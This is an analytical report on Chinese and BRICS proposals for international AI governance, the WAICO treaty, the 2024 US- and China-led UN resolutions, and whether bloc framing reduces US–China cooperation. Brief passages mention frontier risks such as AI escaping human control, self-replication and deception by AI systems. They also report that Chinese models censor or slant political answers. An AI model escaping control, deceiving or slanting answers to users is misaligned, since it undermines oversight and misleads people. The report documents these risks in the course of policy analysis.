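# Chinese and BRICS proposals for global AI governance, and whether bloc framing reduces US–China cooperation

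## The proposals, the institutions and what bloc framing means

Since October 2023 China has made a series of proposals for governing artificial intelligence (AI) internationally, some on its own and some with BRICS, a group of large emerging economies. The first was the Global AI Governance Initiative, a short statement of principles. By July 2026 the series had led to the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), an intergovernmental body based in Shanghai with its own founding treaty. Chinese officials present the proposals as a service to the Global South, or developing countries. Much of their content concerns capacity-building, meaning the training, funding, infrastructure and technology transfer that help poorer countries develop and use AI.

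China and BRICS made their proposals during a period of open rivalry between China and the United States. Some people argue that when the US government portrays China as an adversary, both governments become less willing to cooperate, even on dangers they share. Others respond that the two countries' interests do conflict, and that gentler language would change little.

### Frontier AI and frontier risks

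Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. The term has no fixed technical threshold, so the systems it covers change as developers release stronger ones. Frontier risks are severe harms from these systems, such as loss of human control, large cyberattacks, or help in making biological weapons.

Many of the harms people already attribute to AI are of other kinds. *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), an article from the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio, describes a dispute between those who warn that the next generation of systems could slip out of human control and experts who find the alarm exaggerated. These experts think it draws attention away from discriminatory algorithms, deepfakes, market concentration and abuse of personal data. Diplomatic texts often use a single word, such as "risk" or "safety", for all of these concerns, so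 a government can endorse "safe" AI without agreeing to anything about frontier systems.

The distinction also affects which countries need to take part. The United States and China are the two leading AI powers, so an agreement on frontier risks that omitted either would leave out many frontier systems. Capacity-building does not need both, since China can train officials from Laos or Togo even if the United States objects.

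### Who belongs to BRICS in 2026

Brazil, Russia, India and China held their first summit in 2009, and South Africa attended from 2011. Egypt, Ethiopia, Iran and the United Arab Emirates became full members on 1 January 2024 and Indonesia followed in January 2025, according to Deccan Chronicle's *BRICS Welcomes Indonesia as Member, and 10 Partner Countries*. The group has ten full members and a looser tier of partner countries that includes Belarus, Cuba, Kazakhstan, Malaysia and Nigeria.

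Some lists count Saudi Arabia as the eleventh BRICS member. The Chinese broadcaster CGTN reported that its membership took effect in January 2024 (carried by Hong Kong's The Standard as *Five countries formally join BRICS*). But during Brazil's chairmanship in 2025, two sources with direct knowledge of Saudi policy told Reuters that the kingdom had still not joined, although the BRICS website showed it as a member. One of them, along with a diplomat, said Riyadh did not want to risk angering the United States while the two were negotiating. Abdulaziz Sager, chair of the Gulf Research Center, likewise wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The BRICS Summit 2025* that Saudi Arabia takes part in the group's discussions without having formally joined. In September 2026, DW's *India looks to steer BRICS away from anti-Western turn* still called the kingdom's status "somewhat ambiguous" and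 added that official BRICS materials generally list it. The safest count is ten members, plus Saudi Arabia as a listed participant that has not clearly joined.

The growth of BRICS has made agreement harder. Mihaela Papa, who directs the BRICS Lab at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told DW that the larger membership struggles to reach consensus on various issues, and in April 2025 the group's ministers failed to agree on a joint communiqué. Sahai (2026), writing for the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, also describes an increasingly mixed group. India, which held the chair in 2026, values its defence ties with the United States and has resisted an anti-Western line. A BRICS text on AI therefore shows what China, India, Brazil and the United Arab Emirates could all accept, and is a poor guide to what China would have written alone.

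### What each kind of document can oblige a state to do

The BRICS leaders' New Delhi Declaration of September 2026 is 140 paragraphs long, but like other declarations, it is a political statement that leaders agree on at a summit. A government that later ignores it breaks a promise but does not break the law.

A United Nations General Assembly resolution has a wider audience because every UN member has a vote there, but the Assembly can only make recommendations, except on the UN's own budget and internal affairs. Its recommendations can still lead to action. China Daily (2025) reported that in October 2025 the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun described an AI capacity-building workshop in Beijing as a way of implementing a General Assembly resolution on that subject, though China had no legal duty to hold the workshop.

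Treaties can bind states, but only after several stages. For example, negotiations on the agreement on marine biodiversity in the high seas began in 2004, and governments adopted the final text in June 2023 and opened it for signature that September. By December 2025, 144 countries and the European Union had signed, according to The Star's *China deposits with UN its instrument of ratification* (2025). Only 80 countries and the EU had also ratified or otherwise formally joined the treaty and deposited the document that proves it. The treaty entered into force in January 2026, which made it binding on those that had joined.

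According to Portfolio, a signatory expresses support for a treaty's aim but becomes a full party only through ratification. Before ratification, signatories must still refrain from acts that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose, under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, which sets out the general rules for treaties.

WAICO's founding agreement was still passing through these stages in November 2026. Twenty-nine countries signed it in Shanghai on 16 July. Brunei, Togo, Iran, Sudan and Viet Nam sent representatives to sign on 31 July, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (2026). China's legislature voted to ratify the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Three days later, Guo said that WAICO had 38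 founding members and that China had been the first to ratify, so the figure of 38 counts signatures. Cao and Sun (2026) reported these remarks for Xinhua in *外交部：欢迎并期待更多国家加入世界人工智能合作组织*. Russia's government then accepted the agreement, which has the same legal effect as ratifying it, and instructed its foreign ministry to notify China, according to Vesti's *Принято соглашение о создании Всемирной организации сотрудничества по ИИ*.

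It is harder to establish whether the agreement is in force. *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ*, an article on the Russian business news site Klerk.ru, gives 26 November 2026 as the date it takes effect. The article also gives that date for the Russian government's decree of acceptance, so one date may have been mistaken for the other.

### The proposals by date, and the other forums

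China launched most of the proposals alone, and only one of them is a treaty.

| Date | Proposal or step | Put forward by | Kind of document |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Global AI Governance Initiative | China | Statement of principles |
| July 2024 | Resolution on international cooperation in AI capacity-building | China, with co-sponsors | General Assembly resolution |
| September 2024 | AI Capacity-Building Action Plan for Good and for All | China | National action plan |
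| July 2025 | Leaders' statement on the global governance of AI, Rio de Janeiro | BRICS | Declaration |
| July 2025 | Global AI Governance Action Plan | China | Action plan |
| July 2025 | Proposal to found WAICO | China | Diplomatic proposal |
| November 2025 | Xi Jinping promotes WAICO to Asia-Pacific leaders in Gyeongju | China | Speech |
| June 2026 | White paper on "more just and equitable" global governance | China | Government policy paper |
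| 16 July 2026 | Agreement establishing WAICO | China and 28 other states | Signed treaty |
| 17 July 2026 | Xi's speech on a "just and equitable system" for AI governance | China | Speech |
| September 2026 | New Delhi Declaration | BRICS | Declaration |

Several of these dates cluster around the World AI Conference (WAIC), the annual Shanghai event where China announces many of its AI governance proposals. China proposed WAICO on 26 July 2025, during that year's conference, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), an account from a communications body of post-Soviet states. Countries signed the agreement on the eve of the 2026 conference. Until then, no country had formally announced that it would join, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*.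 KBC's *First global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the 2026 conference that the organisation was a "natural development" of the 2023 Initiative. Less than a year from proposal to signature is fast for a treaty, and may reflect either broad agreement or a text that requires little of its signatories.

Governments also discuss these matters in other forums, most with a Western core. The G7, a club of seven rich democracies, started the Hiroshima AI Process in 2023, through which it issued a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced systems. The OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy market economies, adopted non-binding AI principles in 2019 and revised them in 2024. The Council of Europe, a 46-state human-rights organisation separate from the EU, drew up a convention on AI, human rights, democracy and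 the rule of law, which it describes as the first legally binding international treaty in the field. A series of AI summits began at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023 and continued in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi.

These forums are only partly in competition with the Chinese proposals, although people often call them rivals. China and the United States both endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, and India hosted an AI summit in the same year it chaired BRICS.

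### Bloc framing, and three things people confuse with it

Bloc framing means describing AI governance as a contest between camps of states, so that people judge a proposal by who made it. The best-known American version is the race narrative, the claim that the United States and China are competing to reach decisive AI capabilities first and that the winner will gain lasting dominance. In *AI's Great Power Paradox*, published by the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Emmie Hine, a researcher at the Yale Digital Ethics Center, cites the US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 as a clear example. The plan is titled "Winning the Race" and opens with a quotation from President Trump calling for "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". Hine counts only three substantive references to China in the plan, but its premise is a competition in which China is plainly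 the main rival.

Chinese officials mostly use the language of cooperation. In June 2026 the foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning said AI was not the exclusive domain of major countries and should not become an arena of confrontation, according to Xinhua's *AI not monopoly of major countries or arena of confrontation* (2026). This wording can also divide states into those who share AI and those who would monopolise it. Xi described WAICO as an answer to the call of the Global South. Hine reads China's Action Plan of July 2025 as a challenge to the United States to engage with global governance or look obstructionist. If that reading is right, a government that dislikes a clause in a Chinese text risks appearing hostile to developing countries as a group, which is bloc framing with the roles reversed.

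A critic can consider who made a proposal without engaging in bloc framing. WAICO has its seat in Shanghai, and China's government is the depositary, which keeps the treaty documents. A critic may reasonably ask how much influence the host will have over the staff and the agenda. The objection is bloc framing if the critic would not raise it about the same arrangement in Geneva or Washington.

Arguments about framing also tend to treat hostile words, hostile policies and real conflicts of interest as the same thing. Hostile words are speeches, titles and slogans. Hostile policies harm the other side. For example, the United States uses export controls to restrict sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and China has restricted exports of rare earths, the minerals on which much electronics manufacturing depends. A conflict of interest exists when one side's gain is the other's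 loss. The United States wants to keep its lead in advanced chips and China wants to end it, and a change in wording would not reconcile those aims.

The US can ease restrictions on China even as its race rhetoric intensifies. Shortly before the "Winning the Race" plan came out, the US government announced that it would again let the American chipmaker Nvidia sell its H20 chips to China, after earlier restricting them. Hine describes this as part of a trade deal in which China agreed to loosen its limits on rare-earth exports. Each side had something the other needed. By Hine's figures, China mines roughly 70 percent of rare earths and processes 90 percent, while Nvidia holds 92 percent of the market for graphics processors, the chips that do most AI computing.

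One trade deal cannot show that language never matters. Hostile language might do more damage to cooperation on frontier risks, which requires each government to trust the other with sensitive information, than to trade in chips and minerals, which have buyers and prices. The episode does show why evidence that framing reduces cooperation has to separate the effect of the words from the effect of the policies and interests behind them. If talks collapse just after Washington tightens export controls, for example, the controls alone may explain the collapse.

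### Four questions for every proposal

A fair comparison puts the same questions to a Chinese text as to an American or European one:

1. What does it oblige anyone to do?
2. Who decides?
3. What does it contain on frontier risks?
4. Who joined, and who refused?

The Council of Europe's convention is a useful test case because it is a binding treaty with Western backing. TRT World's *Council of Europe adopts first global treaty on Artificial Intelligence* reported that parties must ensure AI systems are not used to undermine democratic institutions, and must set transparency and oversight requirements, including the identification of AI-generated content. A conference of the parties would make decisions. Portfolio describes it as a forum that would interpret the convention and monitor how states carry it out, but would have no power to impose sanctions. The convention contains few specific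 provisions on frontier risks. It covers human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and applies to loss of control or biological weapons only where they affect those areas.

The Dutch government's treaty database lists 21 signatories to the *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*, including the United States, the United Kingdom and Japan but no BRICS state. The only ratification it records is the EU's, from May 2026. The convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from Council of Europe members, so it had not entered into force by September 2026, two years after it opened for signature. The international lawyer Mujib Jimoh, whose analysis Portfolio summarises, calls this "expressive hard law", a treaty in form that works for now mainly as a signal. Governments gain a reputation for supporting rights-based rules without having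 to change much at home. The same suspicion applies to WAICO, which collected 38 signatures in under four months, until its obligations have had the same scrutiny.

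## China's Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 and Action Plan of 2025

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023, at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's programme for building infrastructure abroad. The *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) described AI's risks as hard to predict and said they required a global response. Five days after the announcement, China's ambassador to the United Nations sent the text to the Secretary-General. His *Letter dated 23 October 2023 from the Permanent Representative of China* (2023) made the Initiative a numbered UN document that diplomats can cite in debates, but UN members did not vote on it.

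The English text of *Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is under a thousand words long. China introduces the provisions as things it "would like to suggest", and nearly all of them use the word "should". It promises no money, sets no deadline and creates no body to monitor compliance. Other governments can still compare China's later conduct with its statements in the text.

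### What the Initiative proposes

Under the Initiative, every country, whatever its size, power or "social system", has the same right to build and use AI. Chinese officials repeat this provision more than any other. "Social system" covers one-party states, so no government would have to change its politics to qualify. China also calls on everyone to share knowledge and release AI on open-source terms, so that anyone can use and adapt it, but does not commit to releasing anything itself. The Initiative does not address how open release conflicts with China's aim of keeping AI out of terrorists' hands, since a developer cannot recall a model once people have downloaded it.

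Under the Initiative, companies and governments that supply AI to another country should respect its sovereignty and "strictly abide by their laws". This is one of the few clauses with a practical meaning for Chinese firms. A Chinese company selling a chatbot in Germany, for example, would have to follow German privacy law. The Chinese version goes further by including a phrase about accepting the other country's legal jurisdiction, quoted in *PRC State-centric AI Governance Weakens Protection of Rights* (Wang, 2026), which the official English text lacks. A foreign government that wanted to hold a Chinese supplier to the Initiative would do better to cite the Chinese text. In the same paragraph, China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion, spread disinformation or interfere in other countries' internal affairs.

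China uses its sharpest language to oppose "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to stop other countries from developing AI, and to oppose disrupting the supply chain through "technological monopolies and unilateral coercive measures". Chinese diplomats use "unilateral coercive measures" to mean sanctions and trade restrictions that one country imposes without UN approval. Read literally, the clause also applies to China's own limits on rare-earth exports, since it doesn't exempt them.

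The Global AI Governance Initiative proposes a "testing and assessment system based on AI risk levels", with different rules for different tiers and categories of AI. It does not specify how many levels there would be, who would do the testing, or what would happen to a system that failed. It also calls on developers to "ensure that AI always remains under human control". This is the closest the Initiative comes to a provision on frontier risks, but it is half a sentence in a list that also includes explainability and accurate data, and the Initiative does not describe what losing control would look like. China also calls on all countries, especially major ones, to take a "prudent and responsible attitude" to military AI.

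In the last provision, China supports "discussions within the United Nations framework" on creating an international body to govern AI, which commits it only to talks. It wants decisions made by consensus, which normally lets any participant block them, and would allow companies, researchers and civil groups to take part.

### The Shanghai Declaration of 2024

The *Shanghai Declaration on Global AI Governance* (Shanghai Foreign Affairs Office, 2024) came next, out of WAIC in July 2024. Cai (2024), in *China shows deep learning in shaping global AI governance*, writes that its purpose was to extend and implement the Initiative's principles. The declaration uses firmer verbs, such as "we agree" and "we resolve", but it is hard to know who "we" are because the text lists no signatories. The drafters close by saying they look forward to "positive responses" from governments and others.

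Its tone is milder than the Initiative's. A short phrase about avoiding technical barriers replaces the attack on exclusive groups and coercive measures, and military AI is left out. It adds public consultation on AI decisions, a promise to monitor AI's effects on employment, and a description of the UN as the "main channel" for governance, a phrase Chinese officials have used ever since. It also extends the call to respect other countries' laws to their "religious and cultural traditions and values" as well.

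### The Action Plan, point by point

The 2025 conference produced a longer document with thirteen points, which China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published as the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025). China released it the same week it first proposed WAICO, and a few days after the United States issued its own AI Action Plan.

| Point | Subject | Most concrete proposal |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Opportunities of AI | Faster building of digital infrastructure |
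| 2 | Innovation | International platforms for scientific cooperation; fewer technology barriers |
| 3 | Use in industry | Cross-border projects, in fields such as health care and farming |
| 4 | Infrastructure | A single system of standards for computing power; help for the Global South |
| 5 | Open source | Cross-border open-source communities, with safety guidelines for them |
| 6 | Data | A global mechanism or platform for sharing data |
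| 7 | Energy and environment | Joint standards for AI's use of energy and water |
| 8 | Technical standards | Faster work through the existing international standards bodies |
| 9 | Public sector | Regular safety assessment of AI in public services |
| 10 | Safety | Risk testing, sharing of information on threats, emergency response |
| 11 | United Nations | Support for a UN scientific panel on AI and a UN dialogue on its governance |
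| 12 | Capacity-building | Joint laboratories, training, mutual recognition of safety assessments |
| 13 | Participation | Exchanges among companies, researchers and think tanks |

Development and access take up most of the list. According to *From innovation to deployment*, an essay in the journal Internet Policy Review, the plan measures progress more by large-scale use of AI among governments, companies and citizens than by breakthroughs at the frontier. That fits points 3, 4 and 9 well. In her comparison for the Australian Institute of International Affairs, Hine found fewer specifics in the Chinese plan than in the American one. However, the American plan mostly directs US government agencies, while the Chinese plan is addressed to the whole world.

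Point 12 comes closest to a commitment, but it only encourages "leading countries in AI to take concrete actions" for developing countries. China is clearly one of those leading countries, yet the point specifies no sum of money or number of trainees.

The 2025 plan adds detail to the Initiative. It backs two named UN mechanisms, whereas the Initiative referred to an unspecified future UN institution, and it backs named standards bodies, including the International Organization for Standardization. It also introduces mutual recognition of safety assessments, so that regulators in Malaysia, for example, could accept a Brazilian laboratory's test of a system without repeating it. This would save poorer countries a good deal of money, but only once everyone had agreed on the tests, and the plan does not propose any.

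The plan also drops the Initiative's clauses on military AI, terrorists, exclusive groups and unilateral coercive measures, and it reduces "human control" to "controllability". It is less combative than the Initiative, even though China published it in the week after Washington published "Winning the Race". China may have wanted a text that as many conference guests as possible could welcome.

### How far the safety provisions reach frontier systems

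Point 10 of the Action Plan is devoted to safety, and several other points also address it. *Special Edition*, a newsletter from Concordia AI, a Beijing-based organisation that works on AI safety, lists the plan's safety measures: risk assessment, shared testing platforms, information-sharing on threats, tools for tracing misuse, and more spending on interpretability, the study of how a model arrives at its outputs. Concordia AI saw strong support for international safety measures in the plan but doubted its practical effect, because it was issued in the conference's name and no government department was publicly responsible for carrying it out.

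None of the Action Plan's thirteen points distinguishes frontier models from ordinary software such as a hospital booking system. The plan sets no capability threshold above which stricter rules apply, and it mentions neither biological weapons nor AI-run cyberattacks. It includes information-sharing and emergency response as ideas, and both would be needed if a Chinese or American laboratory found that a new model could guide a novice through making a pathogen. But the plan does not settle whom the laboratory should tell, how soon, or whether it must hold the model back.

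A lack of Chinese expertise cannot explain the gap. Concordia AI reported that at the same conference Zheng Nanning, a scientist who had briefed China's top leaders on AI that April, warned that systems in charge of their own training could escape human control. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a research academy that advises the government, raised concerns about the misuse of AI for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. An official of the National Development and Reform Commission, China's planning ministry, called for international work on frontier safety research and standards. The Shanghai AI Laboratory published a risk framework, co-written with Concordia AI, that set red lines for cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication and deception by AI systems. An accompanying technical report tested 18 leading models against those red lines.

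People who could have written a chapter on frontier AI were at the venue, but the diplomats were addressing a different audience. China also hosted a meeting there with more than 30 countries and international organisations. Concordia AI concluded from the official account that the meeting dealt mainly with cooperation among developing countries and the gap in access to AI. A government with few AI engineers has more use for a training programme than for a threshold on models it will never build, which may explain why there was no such chapter. Beijing may also prefer not to accept limits on its own laboratories in an international text. The documents alone are not enough to determine which explanation carries more weight.

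### Beijing's wording in 2026

The best source for China's current official position is *More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, a white paper the State Council Information Office published in June 2026. It is mainly about the Global Governance Initiative, which Xi proposed in 2025. Despite the similar name, this is separate from the Global AI Governance Initiative and is a much broader plan to reform international institutions. The paper devotes two paragraphs to AI and mentions it briefly elsewhere.

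In those paragraphs the government lists the Action Plan among its own proposals, which removes some of the doubt over whose plan it was. It repeats the commitment to a central role for the UN. The government also says AI governance should "guard the red line of security and ethics", but the paper does not define that line. The military passage is stronger than in 2023. China now wants countries to keep weapon systems under human control "at all times" and to prevent an AI arms race.

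The complaint about blocs, which the Action Plan omitted, returns in stronger terms in the paper. The government accuses "some countries" of waging "tech wars" and of building "small yards with high walls". Biden administration officials had described their technology controls as a small yard with a high fence, meaning few but strict restrictions. Elsewhere in the paper, the government says that unnamed countries "gang up to form exclusive groups and blocs" and have become "the major source of global turbulence". China is itself using bloc framing here, and it leaves little doubt about which countries belong in which camp.

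Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes the paper as balancing global ambition with financial restraint. The AI passage supports this description. The government gives sums of money for biodiversity and women's development, but for AI it mentions workshops, dialogues and a project called Digital South without a figure.

The foreign minister, Wang Yi, later promised stronger coordination mechanisms on AI when he presented the white paper, as Zhang Lulu reported in *China outlines next steps for advancing Global Governance Initiative* (2026). In July 2026 the planning ministry and other departments jointly issued a further plan for international AI cooperation, according to the Shanghai Municipal Government's *China to step up global cooperation on AI* (2026). Unlike the 2025 plan, it is backed by specific ministries, and it covers eight areas, including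 data, computing power and open-source development.

### Who welcomed the proposals

African governments gave the Initiative its clearest early endorsement. Lingua Sinica's *African Nations Pledge AI Cooperation with China* recounts that they welcomed it in a joint action plan at the China–Africa summit in Beijing in September 2024, and joined China in opposing technological monopolies. In the same document, China agreed to facilitate 20 digital infrastructure projects and the two sides set up a cooperation centre. A year later, MLex's *China, African nations pledge cooperation on cybersecurity, AI governance* (2025) reported a plan to align positions on global AI rules. Because the 2024 endorsement came alongside infrastructure commitments, it is weak evidence of what the signatories think about risk tiers or human control.

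Basu (2026) went further in *China's Pivot on Global AI*, a Carnegie Endowment essay from May, writing that developing countries had "not explicitly endorsed" China's diplomatic push on AI or backed its proposed institutions. The first claim was already hard to reconcile with the African statement of 2024, and the signing of the WAICO agreement in July made the second out of date. He is more convincing when he argues that many of these governments buy Chinese AI and attend Chinese seminars but also see value in human-rights safeguards and do not want to choose a side.

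Western reactions in 2023 were cool, though not entirely hostile. The Diplomat's *China Renews Its Pitch on AI Governance at World Internet Conference* (2023) described the Initiative as "more a collection of vague proposals than concrete policy recommendations", but noted that many of its ideas also appeared in a new US executive order and in the Bletchley Declaration. The Diplomat expected the branding to be a problem because Washington and its allies had avoided signing up to earlier Chinese initiatives, apparently for fear of seeming to back a China-led order.

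Wang makes a similar accusation against Beijing, which she says praises inclusive governance but often declines commitments that others have drafted. Her example of China not signing the Council of Europe's convention is weak, because only the Council's members, the EU and the non-members that had helped draft the treaty could sign it, and China was in none of these groups. Her other examples are better. In September 2024, China refused to endorse a blueprint on military AI that dozens of countries backed in Seoul, and in early 2026 both China and the United States declined to join a declaration at the follow-up summit in Spain.

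### The dispute over sovereignty

The most serious Western criticism is that "sovereignty" protects censorship. China has for years defended "cyber sovereignty", which The Diplomat described as Beijing's claim to a right to censor the internet tightly. China Brief's *CCP Cyber Sovereignty Contains Lessons For AI's Future* traces the newer idea of "AI sovereignty" to it. This link has a basis, since the 2026 white paper still lists respect for cyber sovereignty first among China's principles for the internet.

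Wang makes the case most fully. Chinese regulations from 2023 require providers of generative AI to uphold "core socialist values" and to block content that incites subversion. Tests have found that leading Chinese models refuse to answer or deflect questions about Tiananmen, Xinjiang and Taiwan, and this behavior can persist when the models are used abroad. She cites a study by the China Media Project, a research group, which found that a Ugandan chatbot built on a model from the Chinese company Alibaba echoed Beijing's views of China and softened criticism of Uganda's government. The Action Plan has provisions on privacy but none on access to information or freedom of expression.

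Critics are right that the text of the Initiative's sovereignty clause leaves each government free to censor at home. The Initiative lists "democracy, and freedom" among humanity's common values but sets no minimum standard that national laws must meet. A foreign company told to filter political content could not cite anything in the Initiative to support a refusal.

The other complaint is that Chinese models carry Chinese censorship abroad. This is a complaint about products, and the sovereignty clause helps the importing country address it. A government that wants the filtering removed can make that a legal condition of sale, and China has said that its suppliers should obey. The government could also point out that China opposes using AI to manipulate public opinion in other countries. Beijing might not accept this argument, and a poor country that depends on a cheap Chinese model may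 not want to make it.

Chinese officials answer in terms of development. In October 2026 the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that respecting digital sovereignty means every country should gain the underlying capacity to develop AI independently and find a path suited to its own conditions, according to the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao in *北京称欢迎更多国家探讨人工智能能力建设合作路径* (2026). In the white paper, the government also bases sovereign equality on the UN Charter. Both replies would appeal to a country that fears dependence on foreign technology, whether American or Chinese, but neither addresses censorship. The appeal is not limited to autocracies. Basu points out that India and Indonesia, both democracies, have also used internet shutdowns or content blocking.

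### The dispute over barriers

Analysts also read the clauses on exclusive groups and supply chains as an attack on US export controls. Three months before the Initiative, China's representative told the UN Security Council that "a certain developed country" was building "exclusive small clubs" in pursuit of technological hegemony. ChinaTalk's *Beijing's Vision of Global AI Governance* took this as a reference to American semiconductor controls. The Diplomat saw an "implicit critique" of the same controls in the Initiative itself. The United States justified the controls on military grounds. Gina Raimondo, then commerce secretary, said AI could do profound harm "in the wrong hands and in the wrong militaries".

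Beijing hardly denies that its proposals target export controls. It replies that the controls are wrong and harm other countries too. The Center for Global AI Innovative Governance, based at Fudan University in Shanghai, counts export controls and technology alliances among the forces fragmenting AI governance. It warns that without effective cooperation, developing countries may remain suppliers of data and consumers of products made by others. *AI for good, co-creating the future* (Chen, 2026), by the center's executive director, argues that all countries should have equal rights to develop AI and that China is helping poorer countries exercise those rights.

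The Global South's argument has some merit, since fragmented standards do raise costs for countries that have no part in writing them. But the US chip controls are aimed chiefly at China, which would gain most from their removal. An African government can sincerely support the clause for its own reasons while its vote still helps China's side in a trade dispute. The United States would be condemning its own policy if it signed the clause, regardless of who wrote it.

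The same dispute can extend to frontier risks. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, head of the American AI company Anthropic, published an essay that combined warnings about AI's grave risks with an account of a race between democratic and authoritarian regimes. According to The Straits Times' *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, Guo replied that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only hamper global governance. He did not distinguish the warnings about risk from the account of a race. Less than six weeks later Wang Yi, speaking at a forum in Xiong'an, near Beijing, called for an early and widely agreed framework to keep AI under human control.

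## Chinese and American resolutions at the United Nations

China can publish a statement of principles on its own, but a UN General Assembly resolution must go before 192 other governments. In 2024 the Assembly adopted two resolutions on AI, one led by the United States and one by China, and each country co-sponsored the other's. But in September 2026 the American president told the Assembly that he rejected any "globalist scheme" to control AI.

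### The two resolutions of 2024

On 21 March 2024, the UN General Assembly adopted the US-led resolution *Seizing the opportunities of safe, secure and trustworthy artificial intelligence systems* (A/RES/78/265). It mainly aims to promote trustworthy AI that helps countries meet the Sustainable Development Goals, the UN's development targets for 2030. The Assembly encourages governments to support testing AI systems before deployment and to let users and outsiders report faults, misuse and incidents. It also encourages labels on AI-generated content where technically feasible. A long paragraph on developing countries covers funding, computing power, skills and infrastructure.

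In the resolution's firmest clause, the Assembly calls on states to stop using AI systems that cannot operate in compliance with international human rights law. Read literally, this would rule out much surveillance and censorship software, and the preamble lists damage to "access to information" among the risks of AI. China sponsored the resolution anyway, but risked little because the text is not binding and leaves states to act through their own "distinct national regulatory and governance approaches".

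The China-led resolution, *Enhancing international cooperation on capacity-building of artificial intelligence* (A/RES/78/311), followed on 1 July 2024. It has the narrower purpose of helping developing countries catch up. In it, the UN General Assembly encourages richer states to offer training, technical assistance, joint laboratories and capacity-building centres, and asks the Secretary-General to report on the difficulties poorer countries face. The resolution mentions human rights several times but does not call for an end to the use of abusive systems.

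| | US-led resolution | China-led resolution |
|---|---|---|
| Date | 21 March 2024 | 1 July 2024 |
| Adoption | Without a vote | By consensus |
| Sponsors | 123 | More than 140 |
| Main aim | Safe and trustworthy AI for development | Help for developing countries |
| Most specific safety provision | Testing before deployment, reporting of incidents | Weighing the benefits and risks of open-source AI |
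| Technology transfer | "On mutually agreed terms" | "On mutually agreed terms" |
| Military AI | Excluded | Excluded |

China had to soften its language to get this result. The Global AI Governance Initiative of 2023 opposed "exclusive groups" and "unilateral coercive measures", but the resolution contains neither phrase. It instead notes with concern that actions contrary to international law could hinder AI development, and calls for a "fair, open, inclusive and non-discriminatory business environment". The United States could accept both clauses because it does not regard its technology controls as illegal.

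China's UN ambassador, Fu Cong, interpreted the clause on the business environment differently. Ten days before the adoption, the US Treasury had proposed a rule to restrict and monitor American investment in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing. According to ABC News' *UN adopts Chinese resolution with US support on closing the gap*, Fu thanked the United States for its "positive role" in the negotiations, then told reporters that American actions did not foster an inclusive business environment and called on Washington to lift what he described as sanctions.

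The wording on technology transfer is just as accommodating. The American delegate told the Assembly in March that the United States takes "mutually agreed terms" to mean voluntary. On that reading, neither resolution would pressure American companies to share their technology. China's text also includes respect for intellectual property.

### Who put their names to each text

A state can sponsor a draft resolution by adding its name after other countries have submitted it. UN records confirm that China and the United States each did this for the other's draft. In the UN General Assembly's *63rd plenary meeting* (2024), the word-for-word record of the March session, a Secretariat official names China among the countries that had joined the US-led draft since its submission. The General Assembly's list of additional sponsors for the China-led draft includes the United States, Australia, Japan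 and the United Kingdom.

Neither China nor the United States was an original sponsor of the other's draft, and only Equatorial Guinea, Liberia, Sierra Leone and Zambia were original sponsors of both. China's 27 original co-sponsors included Cuba, Iran, Syria and Venezuela, but no member of the G7. The original co-sponsors of the American draft included most of the United States' European and Asian allies, as well as Brazil, Kenya and South Africa.

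The ten countries now in BRICS did not act as a bloc. Seven of them sponsored both resolutions. Russia and Iran sponsored only China's, while India is on the UN General Assembly's list of sponsors for the American text but not for the Chinese one. India's absence fits its general reluctance to follow a Chinese lead, though a government can also decline to sponsor a text for administrative reasons, such as slow instructions from its capital.

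Adoption without a vote means only that no government forced one, and some may still have had reservations. Mexico sponsored neither text. After the US-led resolution was adopted, Mexico's delegate tried to explain her country's position on it, but the Assembly's president had already moved on to the next item and refused to let her speak.

### What both texts leave out

Both resolutions cover only civilian AI, so neither applies to autonomous weapons or AI used to select targets. The US-led text defines the systems it covers as those "in the non-military domain", and the Chinese text has a similar exclusion. Both governments said they wanted to discuss military AI elsewhere. The American delegate hoped the negotiations would serve as a model for talks on responsible military use. Fu said that China was taking part in negotiations in Geneva on lethal autonomous weapons and broadly supported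 a plan by other countries for a resolution on military AI.

Frontier risks are nearly absent too. Neither resolution has a provision on loss of human control or on AI help in making biological weapons. The US-led resolution comes closer, since it covers testing before release and incident reporting, which a government would want from a frontier laboratory. It also mentions sharing information about the risks of "advanced" systems. But it does not establish who would receive an incident report or what they would do with it. The China-led resolution does little more than acknowledge in general terms that badly designed or maliciously used AI could pose risks.

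China and the United States did reach agreement in 2024, but each endorsed things it already favoured, in words that did not require it to change its policies. The two resolutions are therefore good evidence that rivals can negotiate a text together, but much weaker evidence that they could agree to limit their own most capable systems.

### China's capacity-building work at the UN

China built a programme on its resolution. In September 2024 it issued its AI Capacity-Building Action Plan, and that December it set up a Group of Friends for International Cooperation on AI Capacity-building with Zambia. At the UN, a group of friends is an informal group of countries that discuss a subject and coordinate their positions. It cannot make decisions for other UN members. UN Web TV's *High-level Meeting on International Cooperation on Capacity-building of Artificial Intelligence* records another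 event that China and Zambia co-hosted, which aimed to bridge gaps in access to AI and share its benefits equally.

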